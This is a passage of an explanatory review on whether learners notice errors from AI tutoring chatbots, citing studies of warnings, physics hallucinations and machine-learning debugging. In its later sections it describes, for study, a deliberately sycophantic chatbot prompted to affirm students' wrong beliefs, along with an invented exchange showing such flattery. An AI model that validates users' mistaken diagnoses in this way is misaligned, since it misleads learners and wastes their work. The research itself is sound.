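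This calculation assumes that the two groups were otherwise comparable, and it leaves out learners who noticed an error but couldn't find the right answer. It does show that at least half of the learners did not recover, even allowing for those who noticed the error silently. They either missed the error or saw it and couldn't correct it.

To judge how well learners tell true answers from false ones, researchers also need to know how often they report correct answers, as well as errors. Someone who presses the button under every reply will catch every error without distinguishing between the two.

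### Planted errors and natural ones

Li and colleagues planted errors that bore directly on the topic at hand. A language model's own errors vary much more, and many are harmless. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for tutoring. The tutors found factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor changed to 3. Another contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle", which a pupil would notice at once.

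Other natural errors look much more like planted ones. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. Some of the feedback covered two measures of how strongly variables are related. Pearson's coefficient is meant for numerical measurements such as height. Spearman's uses ranks, so it also suits ordinal data such as satisfaction ratings from "poor" to "excellent". Six pieces of feedback did not mention that Spearman's coefficient is valid for ordinal data. A student could miss this omission and later choose the wrong measure for a survey.

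The exam study distinguishes errors that students can easily identify, which mainly waste their time and try their patience, from convincing explanations that teach a wrong concept. It assumes that the convincing explanations do more lasting harm. The sharp drop in practice accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiment supports this assumption, at least over a single session.

Natural errors can also develop over a conversation. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose chatbot repeatedly failed to solve an exercise about faulty code and eventually claimed that the code had no fault. Repeated failure gives a student more reason for suspicion than a single false statement does. Planted factual errors also do not cover ignored instructions. *EduWild* (2026) studied real conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up and found more breaches of the teacher's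 workflow and boundaries than cases of incorrect content.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones in frequency. An experiment with planted errors measures how much an error harms learning once it reaches a learner, but not how often that happens. If natural errors affected one topic in a hundred and each lowered a learner's score on that topic by 35 points, the average loss over all topics would be about a third of a point. That would be negligible for most students, but a student who met an error would still lose 35 points on that topic. Errors do not always reduce learning, however. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) observed learning gains in a mathematics tutoring system despite hallucinated feedback.

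Student complaints are a poor guide to how often errors occur. *WIP* (2025) describes an AI homework tutor for an undergraduate course on electrical circuits. One of 66 responses reported errors in the feedback. Another student's answer matched the one the tutor showed as correct, but the tutor marked it wrong, a contradiction visible on the screen. If circuit students overlook other errors as often as the statistics learners did, the true number of errors would be several times higher than the complaints suggest.

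### Shorter answers

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested one version of a chatbot that gave shorter answers and another that always expressed uncertainty. They built on earlier findings that learners trust chatbots too much, receive more text than they can process, and put quick results ahead of understanding. The study again used a quasi-experimental design and a Bayesian analysis in a science and mathematics course.

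Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that contained logical fallacies, which are steps of reasoning that do not follow. For example, a chatbot might say that larger samples give more precise estimates, and that Ben's estimate is more precise than Asha's, so Ben must have the larger sample. This conclusion does not follow because Ben's data might vary less, and a careful reader can notice that without looking anything up. A short answer keeps the premise and conclusion close together, so the reader does not have to remember the premise through several paragraphs of definitions.

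The false formula for the standard error, by contrast, contains no faulty step, so it is as hard to judge in a one-line answer as in a long one. The learner has to check it in the textbook, and Li and colleagues found that shorter answers did not lead learners to use other resources more. Shorter answers evidently made the reasoning easier to inspect without giving learners a reason to look beyond it.

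Earlier research suggests why extra text can do harm. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), many learners judged incorrect ChatGPT answers to be correct, partly because of the layout and additional information that seemed right. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies that they could notice.

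A shorter answer also contains fewer statements that could be false. If each sentence independently had a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a reply of twenty sentences would contain at least one error about a third of the time, and a reply of five sentences about a tenth of the time. The risk per sentence may change when a model writes less, but the learner still has less to check.

Short answers can work as a scaffold, because they make arguments simple enough for a beginner to judge. A teacher could set a length limit in the system prompt and relax it as students get better at following longer reasoning. The limit must leave room for the steps a beginner needs, since students cannot check the reasoning if the answer gives only the final number. Students also need a way to catch errors of fact, such as a link to the relevant textbook page.

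### An expression of doubt in every answer

Learners were less likely to adopt incorrect answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

Learners can adopt fewer errors without learning more. Suppose that 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and that a learner who cannot tell which ones accepts 90 per cent of the right and wrong answers alike. The learner accepts 9 wrong answers and 81 right ones. If constant expressions of doubt cut acceptance of both to 60 per cent, the learner accepts 6 wrong answers and 54 right ones, avoiding 3 errors but losing 27 correct explanations. The learner is better off only if an error does more than nine times as much harm as a correct explanation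 does good, or if the learner gets the missing explanations elsewhere.

Caution is different from discernment. A cautious learner accepts fewer of the chatbot's answers, while a discerning one accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Caution can lead to discernment if learners who distrust the chatbot turn to the textbook. If they carry on without help, they avoid the chatbot's mistakes but also miss its correct explanations.

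### Why a warning on every answer cannot point to the wrong one

Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability, makes the limitation exact:

P(wrong | warning) = P(warning | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(warning)

The left-hand side is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that it carries a warning. When every answer carries one, P(warning | wrong) and P(warning) both equal 1, so the left-hand side equals P(wrong), the probability before the learner saw the warning. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance that a given answer is wrong is still one in ten after the learner sees the warning.

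A blanket warning can teach someone who didn't know it that chatbots make errors, but only once. After that, the learner still needs to know where the errors are. Participants in the 2025 experiment had a similar reminder, since they were told to report problems and had a button under every reply, but they reported only about 15 per cent of the errors.

Tests of general warnings have produced weak and mixed results. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard notice on medical students in a randomised trial. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, the notice did not change how far the students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. The review also covers an intervention that made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation. In another experiment,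 with 400 participants, a permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally did not help people rely on the model when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after making poor decisions.

The constant uncertainty expressed by Li and colleagues' chatbot changed behaviour more than the notice in the medical trial did. One plausible reason is that learners read an answer but soon stop noticing a fixed line at the edge of the screen. The setting and the learners also differed, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

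A classroom experiment in Tokyo shows that a warning about errors can change pupils' behaviour even when there are no errors. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, gave 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 a program for practising systems of linear equations, in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Some pupils, chosen at random, read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to its messages. The researchers wrote fixed rules for all the hints, which contained no errors in either version.

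Pupils who read the warning that the hints came from an unreliable source asked for more of them, averaging 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned pupils may have wanted to clarify guidance they doubted, or may have become more aware of their own uncertainty.

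### What a selective warning would require

A selective warning, shown on only some answers, is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so the software needs a signal that distinguishes them. Blanchard and colleagues point to semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The software asks the question several times, groups the replies by meaning and measures the spread. If ten replies all mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, and it rises as they divide into more groups of similar size. The software will miss a misconception that the model gives every time, as will a student who repeats a question by hand.

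The rarity of errors causes a further difficulty. If a detector flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones, its usefulness depends heavily on what share of answers are wrong.

| Out of 1,000 answers | If 1 in 10 is wrong | If 1 in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a warning | 80 | 8 |
| Right answers with a warning | 90 | 99 |
| Chance that an answer with a warning is wrong | 47% | 7% |
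| Chance that an answer without a warning is wrong | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Warnings about errors need to be much more precise when the model is better. When one answer in ten is wrong, a learner who checks every flagged answer finds an error almost half the time. When one in a hundred is wrong, about thirteen in fourteen checks find nothing, and the learner may well stop checking. For half the warnings to be accurate at that lower error rate, the detector could flag only about 0.8 per cent of correct answers. In the LearnLM trial, where the tutor was reliable, the same detector would have flagged about 361 correct drafts to catch at most five faulty ones.

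The model must also express its doubt in words that match the signal. Developers cannot assume that it will. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises research that found English-language models less accurate when they use expressions of certainty. A learner who checked only the hesitant answers would then be checking the wrong ones. The experiments on internal activity described earlier suggest that models often have a usable signal that their wording fails to convey. Blanchard and colleagues report that when researchers matched a model's explanations to its actual confidence, people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

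In a long reply, the warning also needs to show where the uncertainty is. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of uncertainty in long answers, points out that users who notice a cue must still decide which uncertain parts deserve attention and what to do about them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty at different levels of detail in a large experiment. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. Marks on relations within the answer reduced web searches and clicks on links, and people reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. An uncertainty rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

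People may have assumed that unmarked text was correct, or that the marks meant someone had already done the checking for them. If so, a selective warning should send learners to a source outside the chatbot. A useful warning about the standard error would identify the formula as the doubtful part and open the textbook at the right page.

Experiments with planted errors could show how much learners would gain from better error detectors before anyone builds them. Researchers know which answers contain the errors they planted, so they can imitate a perfect detector by attaching warnings to only those answers. They could then add false alarms and missed errors to find the point at which learners stop paying attention to the warnings. If learners ignored even perfect warnings, better detectors would not help them much.

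A simpler option is to warn learners about types of content instead of single answers. A statistics teacher might tell students that the course chatbot explains averages well but often confuses the conditions for choosing a test. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it appropriately in three kinds of task. Stringham (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, also found a positive effect on how well people could anticipate a model's errors, but not on the accuracy of people and model working together. Stringham concludes that the approach needs better automatic methods for finding failure patterns. Teachers would also have to retest the chatbot after each change of model, because an outdated list could lead students to check the wrong answers.

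## Two studies in which learners noticed the errors

Learners can be far better at spotting a chatbot's errors than the 15 per cent reporting rate in the statistics experiment suggests. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), engineering students who were shown a language model's answers to physics questions rejected 92 per cent of the wrong ones. In Steinbach and colleagues' trial of mathematics feedback, learners who met more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, and even a group whose feedback was always wrong made progress. Neither study resembles ordinary homework, though, and the differences explain much of the results.

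### Errors that repeat

Deutsch and Oca needed real errors to show students, so they first tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, on two standard multiple-choice tests. The Force Concept Inventory covers Newton's ideas about force and motion and requires no calculation. The Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism covers electric charges, magnetic forces and the currents that changing magnetic fields produce. They gave the model a screenshot of each question 100 times, each time in a new conversation, and it had to reply with a single letter.

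GPT-5.1 chose the right letter in 76 per cent of trials on 20 mechanics questions and 57 per cent on 26 questions about electricity and magnetism. Its accuracy differed sharply from question to question. In mechanics, it was right every time on eleven questions and 98 times out of 100 on three more. It never got three others right, and on two of those it picked the same wrong letter all 100 times. In electricity and magnetism, it was always right on eleven questions and never right on two, and on one of those two it gave the same wrong letter in 87 of 100 replies.

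Asking again would expose only some of these errors. When a model splits evenly between two options, two replies disagree half the time. On the question with 87 identical wrong replies, two replies would both give that wrong letter about three times in four (0.87² ≈ 0.76). On the two worst mechanics questions, a student who asked many times would probably never see a different answer.

Some repeated errors come from misreading a picture rather than from not knowing the physics. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, put a modified question from the mechanics test to a range of OpenAI models, 40 times each. A steel ball on a string moves in a horizontal circle, the string breaks, and the student must choose the arrow that shows the ball's path. The replies were correct that the ball flies off along the tangent, the straight line that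 touches the circle at the point of release, but many then gave an arrow that was not the tangent. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same wrong arrow all 40 times.

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, found the same kind of error on a test that had never been online, so the models could not have memorised the answers. In one question, Alice passes under a bridge on a boat while a drone flies straight across the river, and the task is to say whether the drone is faster when measured from the boat or from the bridge. It is faster from the boat, whatever the two speeds are, because Alice also sees the drone moving backwards along the river. If the drone crosses at 4 metres per second and the boat travels at 3, Alice measures 5. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds. It applied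 the right physics but mistakenly took the drone's path to run partly along the river. About 84 per cent of first-year physics students answered correctly.

Deutsch and Oca's accuracy figures probably understate what a student would get from the same model in an ordinary chat. When software uses GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's programming interface, the model answers without reasoning first unless the developer requests it, and OpenAI recommends more reasoning for complex tasks. Deutsch and Oca mention no such setting, and a one-letter reply leaves no room for written working. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, typed university exam problems into the ordinary ChatGPT website, asked for step-by-step solutions and marked them by hand. ChatGPT-5.1 earned about 99 per cent of the marks in mechanics and 98 per cent in electromagnetism. On problems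 that required reading a diagram, it earned 96 and 94 per cent respectively. Exam problems are not concept tests, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 57 per cent and the mid-nineties.

Newer models also do better on the mechanics test itself. In *Whither A.I. tutors in physics*, Reid and Galloway asked each question ten times and got 86 per cent from ChatGPT-5.2, against 69 per cent from the older GPT-4o. On Tufino and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 scored 73 per cent without reasoning and about 85 per cent with it, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 97 per cent. But reasoning hardly helped on the drone question, where GPT-5.2 scored near zero at every setting. Reid and Galloway found that ChatGPT sometimes reported 99 per cent confidence on questions it never answered correctly. On questions like these, asking again or checking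 the stated confidence would not reveal the error, so the student has to notice it unaided.

### Thirty-eight students and four solutions

Deutsch and Oca recruited students through flyers and university mailing lists. The 38 who completed the survey were all studying engineering and had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student saw four physics questions, along with the option GPT-5.1 had chosen and its short justification, then stated whether each solution was correct and how confident they were. They were told not to use AI tools. Two of the solutions were wrong, both for questions on which the model had given the same wrong answer in most trials.

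| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

Students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9 per cent) and right solutions in 60 of 76 (78.9 per cent). They were therefore discerning and not just suspicious.

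The paper's text partly contradicts these figures. In their results, Deutsch and Oca write that students were less accurate at rejecting hallucinated solutions than at accepting correct ones, but their counts show the opposite. Their discussion states this correctly and describes the students as somewhat cautious. They also conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" hallucinated solutions, which is harsh, given that the students rejected 70 out of 76.

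The evidence that students were cautious is weaker than it looks from the totals, because 12 of the 16 mistaken rejections concern a single question. Without it, students rejected 4 of 38 right solutions, or 10.5 per cent, which is close to the 7.9 per cent of wrong solutions they accepted. That question may simply have been hard. Students who work out their own answer and compare it with the chatbot's will reject a right solution whenever their own is wrong. This would happen often on a question in Tufino and colleagues' test about how a swinging pendulum moves once its support is in free fall. Only about 31 per cent of students got it right, while both Gemini models did so every time.

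The same reasoning may explain why the Duke students caught so many wrong solutions. Tufino and colleagues found that the wrong options the models chose most often were often different from the ones students chose most often. A chatbot that misreads a drawing can fail a question that most students find easy, as GPT-5.2 did with the drone, and those students will then notice that something is wrong. They don't get this warning when a chatbot repeats a common misconception. Students also need less knowledge to reject a solution than to solve the problem, because they can see that option C is wrong without knowing which option is right.

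The study used only four solutions and 38 students, so its estimates are imprecise. If every judgement were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 16 per cent for accepting a wrong solution and from about 13 to 31 per cent for rejecting a right one. The real uncertainty is greater because all 38 students judged the same four solutions, so the judgements are not independent. Only two of the solutions were wrong, and testing more students would not show whether those two are typical of the errors a chatbot makes. The students also volunteered in response to a flyer about AI errors, so they may be more alert to such errors than their classmates.

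### Do heavy users notice less?

In Deutsch and Oca's study, students who used AI more often tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.364, p = 0.025). Students who rated themselves as better at detecting hallucinations also tended to score lower, but this correlation was not significant at the 0.05 level (−0.301, p = 0.066).

The correlation between heavier use and lower scores does not show that heavy use dulls students' judgement. Deutsch and Oca call the score detection accuracy, but it counts all four judgements, including those of correct solutions. The 38 students made 22 mistakes in total, rejecting correct solutions 16 times and accepting wrong ones only six times. The correlation could therefore arise largely because frequent users rejected more correct solutions, which would be almost the opposite of over-reliance.

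Even taken at face value, the correlation of −0.364 is imprecise. With 38 students, it is compatible with true values from about −0.6, a strong relationship, to about −0.05, a negligible one. The average score was 3.4 out of 4, so most students scored near the top and a few mistakes determined how they ranked. The direction of cause is also unclear, since students who find physics difficult may turn to chatbots more often and would also judge solutions less well.

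Students' confidence in individual judgements was a poor guide to their accuracy. Most reported high confidence whether or not they were right, and several of the six who accepted a wrong solution from the chatbot were highly confident.

### Why most rejections could still be mistaken

Half of the solutions in the survey were wrong, which is far more than a student would meet in coursework with a good model. As with automatic warnings, that changes what a rejection is worth. As an illustration that is not in the paper, suppose that a student asks for 100 answers, that 10 of them are wrong, and that the student judges them at the rates in the survey:

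- wrong answers rejected: 10 × 0.921 ≈ 9
- right answers rejected: 90 × 0.211 ≈ 19

The student flags about 28 answers, and only a third of those flags are correct. In the survey itself, 81 per cent of rejections were correct (70 of 86), although the students' skill is the same in both calculations. Europhysics News (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 answered 94 per cent of a set of university physics questions correctly. With 6 wrong answers in 100, just over one flag in five would be correct.

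Whether this is good or bad depends on what the student does with the flagged answers. A student who looks up all 28 in a textbook finds nine errors, or about one for every three checks. The other 19 checks confirm correct answers, which is still useful to someone learning the subject. If the student instead discards the flagged answers, they avoid the nine errors but lose 19 correct explanations, and may keep the misconception that led them to reject a correct one. Acceptance is much more informative than a flag, because only about one of the 72 or so accepted answers is wrong.

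The rates would probably differ outside the survey. People reject answers more readily when they expect many errors, and a survey about hallucinations gives them good reason to expect some. Students who see mostly correct answers would presumably grow more trusting, so the illustration probably overstates how many right answers they would reject and understates how many wrong ones they would accept.

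### Progress with feedback that was always wrong

In Steinbach and colleagues' trial, 252 learners were randomly assigned to four groups and solved twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform. Three groups received feedback written by a language model. Hallucinations affected none of the feedback in the first group, half in the second and all of it in the third. The fourth group received no feedback. In each lesson, learners answered two questions before and after practice, and their learning gain was the difference between the two scores.

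Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always correct or always wrong, and both groups gained more than the group without feedback. The always-wrong group also took longer and reported more confusion than the group without feedback. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, and those who began with more knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback. The findings on usefulness are unclear, because Steinbach and colleagues write both that the always-wrong group found the feedback more useful than the other two groups did and that usefulness declined as errors increased.

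Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the inaccuracies, spent more time on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics. Nagashima and colleagues point to earlier research on worked examples with errors, which found that correcting wrong solutions can lead to deeper understanding than studying only correct ones. But learners who are asked to correct a solution already know it is wrong, while those in the always-wrong group had to find that out themselves.

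Three features of the trial count against the explanation or at least leave it unproven. The first is that learners answered the same questions before and after practice. So did the learners without feedback, so familiarity alone cannot account for the other groups' advantage. But a learner who puzzles over strange feedback may remember that question and get it right the second time without being able to solve a new one. With only two questions per lesson, even a little of this could produce a sizeable gain. A test with new problems would show whether the learners had learned a method.

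Steinbach and colleagues report no significant gain for the group with errors in half of its feedback. This result is harder to explain, because a mixture should help if correct feedback helps and noticing wrong feedback also helps. One possibility is that consistent feedback, even if consistently wrong, is easier to handle. A learner who finds the first few comments wrong can distrust the rest and work alone, and will be right to do so if all the feedback is wrong. When only half of it is wrong, neither trusting nor distrusting all of it works, so the learner has to judge each comment separately. It is equally possible that the mixed group did gain and that the trial was too small to show it, since equal groups would have had only 63 learners each. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ.

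If learners gained because they noticed the errors, those who were better at noticing them should have gained more. Learners with more prior knowledge did recognise the faulty feedback more readily, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how the feedback affected learning. This casts further doubt on the explanation but does not rule it out, because learners who start with high scores have less room to improve. The most direct test would compare learners within the always-wrong group to see whether those who doubted the feedback improved more than those who believed it.

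Another explanation is that feedback with a mistake in it can still contain useful mathematics, even if learners don't notice the mistake. Suppose a learner is stuck on 3*x* + 5 = 20, and the feedback subtracts 5 from both sides, gets 3*x* = 14 by mistake and divides by 3. The answer is wrong, but the method is right, so a learner who copies it can solve the next equation correctly. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found evidence for this in an earlier experiment, reported in *Math Education with Large Language Models*. Learners who read explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers gained less than those who read correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answer.

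This would also help reconcile the trial with the statistics experiment, where errors roughly halved practice scores. A false rule, such as the wrong formula for the standard error, leaves the learner with no sound method to copy. Steinbach and colleagues call for research that distinguishes types of error, and comparing slips with false rules looks like a good place to begin. Until someone makes that comparison, the trial is only weak evidence that hallucinations are harmless to learners, and it doesn't show that teachers should leave them in.

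### Judging on request and noticing while learning

Deutsch and Oca asked students whether each solution was correct, a question nobody asks them during homework. In the statistics experiment, learners reported errors as a side task while working through a set of practice problems. The Duke students only had to judge four short solutions, one at a time.

The learners' accuracy ratings in Steinbach and colleagues' study have a similar limitation. Learners could rate the feedback as inaccurate even if they had not questioned it until they were asked for a rating. The extra time and confusion in the always-wrong group are better signs that learners noticed something during practice, but they do not show that learners knew what was wrong. A confused learner might return to the problem or decide that they are bad at mathematics.

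A general warning is a weaker prompt than a direct question. The pupils in Tokyo who read that their tutor could make mistakes asked for more hints, but class cancellations kept many from taking the final test, so Nagashima and colleagues could not report whether the warning helped them learn. The researchers also caution that pupils who ask for more hints are not necessarily reflecting, since they can use hints to avoid thinking.

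Prior coursework matters at least as much as the prompt. Most of the Duke students were not novices, because they had studied or were studying the subjects of the questions. A first-week mechanics student who has never heard that a ball released from circular motion moves off along the tangent could not have done the same, however plainly someone asked. Steinbach and colleagues' finding about prior knowledge is consistent with this.

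The errors were also easier to catch than many in practice. A wrong letter on a multiple-choice question is a single claim that the student can compare with the other options on the page. By contrast, Deutsch and Oca cite an experiment on programming questions in which participants overlooked errors in nearly 40 per cent of cases and often preferred the chatbot's clear and professional explanations to correct human answers.

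A correct answer can also come with a wrong explanation, which a yes-or-no judgement of the final option would miss. One of Tufino and colleagues' questions concerns a container of water sliding down a rough slope. GPT-5.2 once generated an explanation in which the water's surface tilts more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible, then misread the drawing and picked the correct option. A student who checked that reply against an answer key would find a match and might learn the impossible explanation.

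Errors were also frequent in both studies. Learners in the always-wrong group had twelve chances to become suspicious, and half of the solutions in the Duke survey were wrong. Neither study included a condition with rare errors, which would be closest to what students now encounter.

Teachers can recreate the Duke conditions by handing out a chatbot's solutions after a topic has been taught and asking students to mark them. Students who do this well can recognise errors in material they have studied, but they may not look for errors when they are alone with a new topic and a deadline.

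## A chatbot that agrees with beginners' mistakes in machine learning

In the experiments described so far, the chatbot made the errors. A student can also introduce an error by telling the chatbot a wrong explanation of what is wrong with their code, which the chatbot then accepts. Two studies examine this in machine learning, where programs learn to make predictions from examples. Mistakes are hard to see in this field because a badly trained model still runs and makes predictions, whereas ordinary faulty code often crashes or fails a test. A beginner also rarely knows how good the predictions could be.

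### Who directs the work

In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) watched eight students at a Canadian university repair a faulty script. The students knew the basics of machine learning. During a one-hour session, they thought aloud and could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) freely. The script trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict who has a high income. The researchers had planted three problems. The trees could grow without limit, which leads to overfitting, where the model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. The script also split the data into training and test sets without shuffling them, and the data contained few high earners.

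The researchers scored each repaired model with the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of people labelled high earners who really are, with recall, the share of real high earners whom the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. With ten low earners for every high earner, a model that labels everyone a low earner is 91 per cent accurate but identifies none of the high earners.

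The original script scored 0.16 and the researchers' best version about 0.32. The students' versions ranged from 0 to 0.28, so at least one student made the model worse. Two students fixed all three problems.

Some students led the chatbot by forming an idea and asking something specific, such as which settings matter most in a random forest. Others asked what was wrong with the code and followed the suggestions. Four of the five top scorers led in at least half of their exchanges. Students who led were more likely to ignore good advice, while those who followed were more likely to accept bad advice. The students who led may have scored better because they already knew more, rather than because they led. Final scores correlated strongly with scores on a short knowledge quiz taken beforehand (r = 0.93, though with eight students the true value could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.99).

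Leading also carried a risk. One student asked for code to put all the features on a common scale. A random forest doesn't need this, because each tree only compares a feature with a threshold, but ChatGPT provided the code and the student continued in the wrong direction. Bo and colleagues found that the chatbot did not firmly correct mistaken ideas, though they saw no extravagant flattery.

### Building an agreeable and a corrective chatbot

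In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) then tested how such agreement affected 24 undergraduates. Most had taken or were taking an introductory machine learning course, and they averaged about three out of five on a basic quiz. Each student repaired two models, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic one, in varying order. One task used the random forest again, and the other used logistic regression, which predicts a category from a weighted sum of features, to identify good wines. The researchers planted four problems in each script.

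Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 in two stages. First, a model with access to the solutions read the student's message and listed the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. Then a second model, which had this list but not the full solutions, wrote the reply. The system prompt for the high-sycophancy version required the model to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, suggest fixes that matched them, and never correct or redirect the student. The low-sycophancy version had no instruction about agreement, but GPT-4.1 tended to correct misconceptions when given an explicit list of them.

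Before the experiment, the researchers compared the two versions on 80 questions that contained a misconception. GPT-4o, acting as a blind judge, rated the high-sycophancy version more validating on 90 per cent of them and the low-sycophancy version more accurate on 68 per cent. On 80 open questions, its ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly for validation or accuracy, although a human expert who reviewed a sample still often found the high-sycophancy version more validating. The two versions scored within two percentage points of each other on computer science exam questions, so the prompt had not made the high-sycophancy version generally less capable.

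In the experiment, students first wrote down what they thought was wrong. They rated 12 statements about the task from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes, and rated the statements again. Nobody told them that the chatbots differed.

### What agreement cost the students

| Result | High sycophancy | Low sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible F1 improvement achieved | 4.8% | 49.3% |
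| Share of the work spent over-relying on the chatbot | 47.4% | 3% |
| Confidence in beliefs that were wrong at the start | No significant change | Moved towards the truth |

If a model starts at 0.16 and could reach 0.32, achieving 49.3 per cent of the possible improvement raises its score to about 0.24, while achieving 4.8 per cent raises it to just under 0.17. The average gain with the high-sycophancy chatbot was not significantly different from zero. Results varied so widely that some students must have made their models worse.

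Students asked both chatbots a similar proportion of questions based on misconceptions and acted on the advice about equally often, so the difference lay mainly in the replies. The over-reliance figures depend on researchers' judgements, and one of the two people who classified the work had run the sessions and knew the study's purpose. That could not have affected the F1 scores, which a program calculates.

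The effect on beliefs was narrower. After adjustment for starting beliefs and other factors, students' confidence-weighted accuracy was about 22 points lower with the high-sycophancy chatbot than with the low-sycophancy one, but the number of statements they judged correctly did not differ significantly. The improvement with the low-sycophancy chatbot came from students' ratings moving towards the truth on statements they had initially misjudged. Frequent chatbot users seemed less affected by sycophancy, although that estimate was only about twice its standard error.

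Only seven of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to agreement. Another five noticed a different one, such as the formatting, and twelve noticed none. Students rated the chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They rated the low-sycophancy chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for improving their model, so they had some awareness of the effects. But some blamed themselves for the difference. One thought they had done worse with the high-sycophancy chatbot because their own questions were uninformed.

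### One wrong diagnosis, step by step

The following exchange is invented, but its technical details come from the wine task. A student sees a poor score and wrongly decides that the model is overfitting. The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model simple, but this model is already too constrained to learn the pattern. Its features are also on very different scales, with the values for sulphur dioxide about a million times larger than those for acidity.

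The student asks how to add regularisation to stop the overfitting. The chatbot calls this a sharp diagnosis, explains how regularisation works, and provides code that lowers a setting called C from 1 to 0.01, which strengthens the penalty in this software. The student runs the code, but the F1 score does not improve.

This result is evidence against overfitting. But the chatbot has already confirmed that diagnosis, so the student concludes that the penalty is still too weak and asks how to strengthen it. The chatbot suggests setting C to 0.001. The student could spend the rest of the session strengthening the penalty without checking whether the model is overfitting. The researchers' own solution puts the features on a common scale and raises C to 100.

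In the wine task, the chatbot also endorsed a participant's mistaken idea and wrote irrelevant code for it. The student took this to mean they were on the right track and spent several exchanges trying to get the code to run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

### Why comparing answers with one's own beliefs fails

In the invented exchange, the chatbot's explanation of regularisation could be correct, and a textbook would confirm it. Its one false statement is that the student's diagnosis is right, which is a hallucination in the sense used here. But unlike in an ordinary hallucination, the false idea came from the student rather than the model, and the chatbot added accurate material around it.

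Many students check a chatbot's answer for errors by asking whether it fits what they expect. If the chatbot based its answer on what the student already believes, the answer will fit even when that belief is wrong, and the student may take the match as independent confirmation.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Such a person updates their belief in a hypothesis *h* after seeing an example *d* by Bayes' rule:

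P(*h* | *d*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

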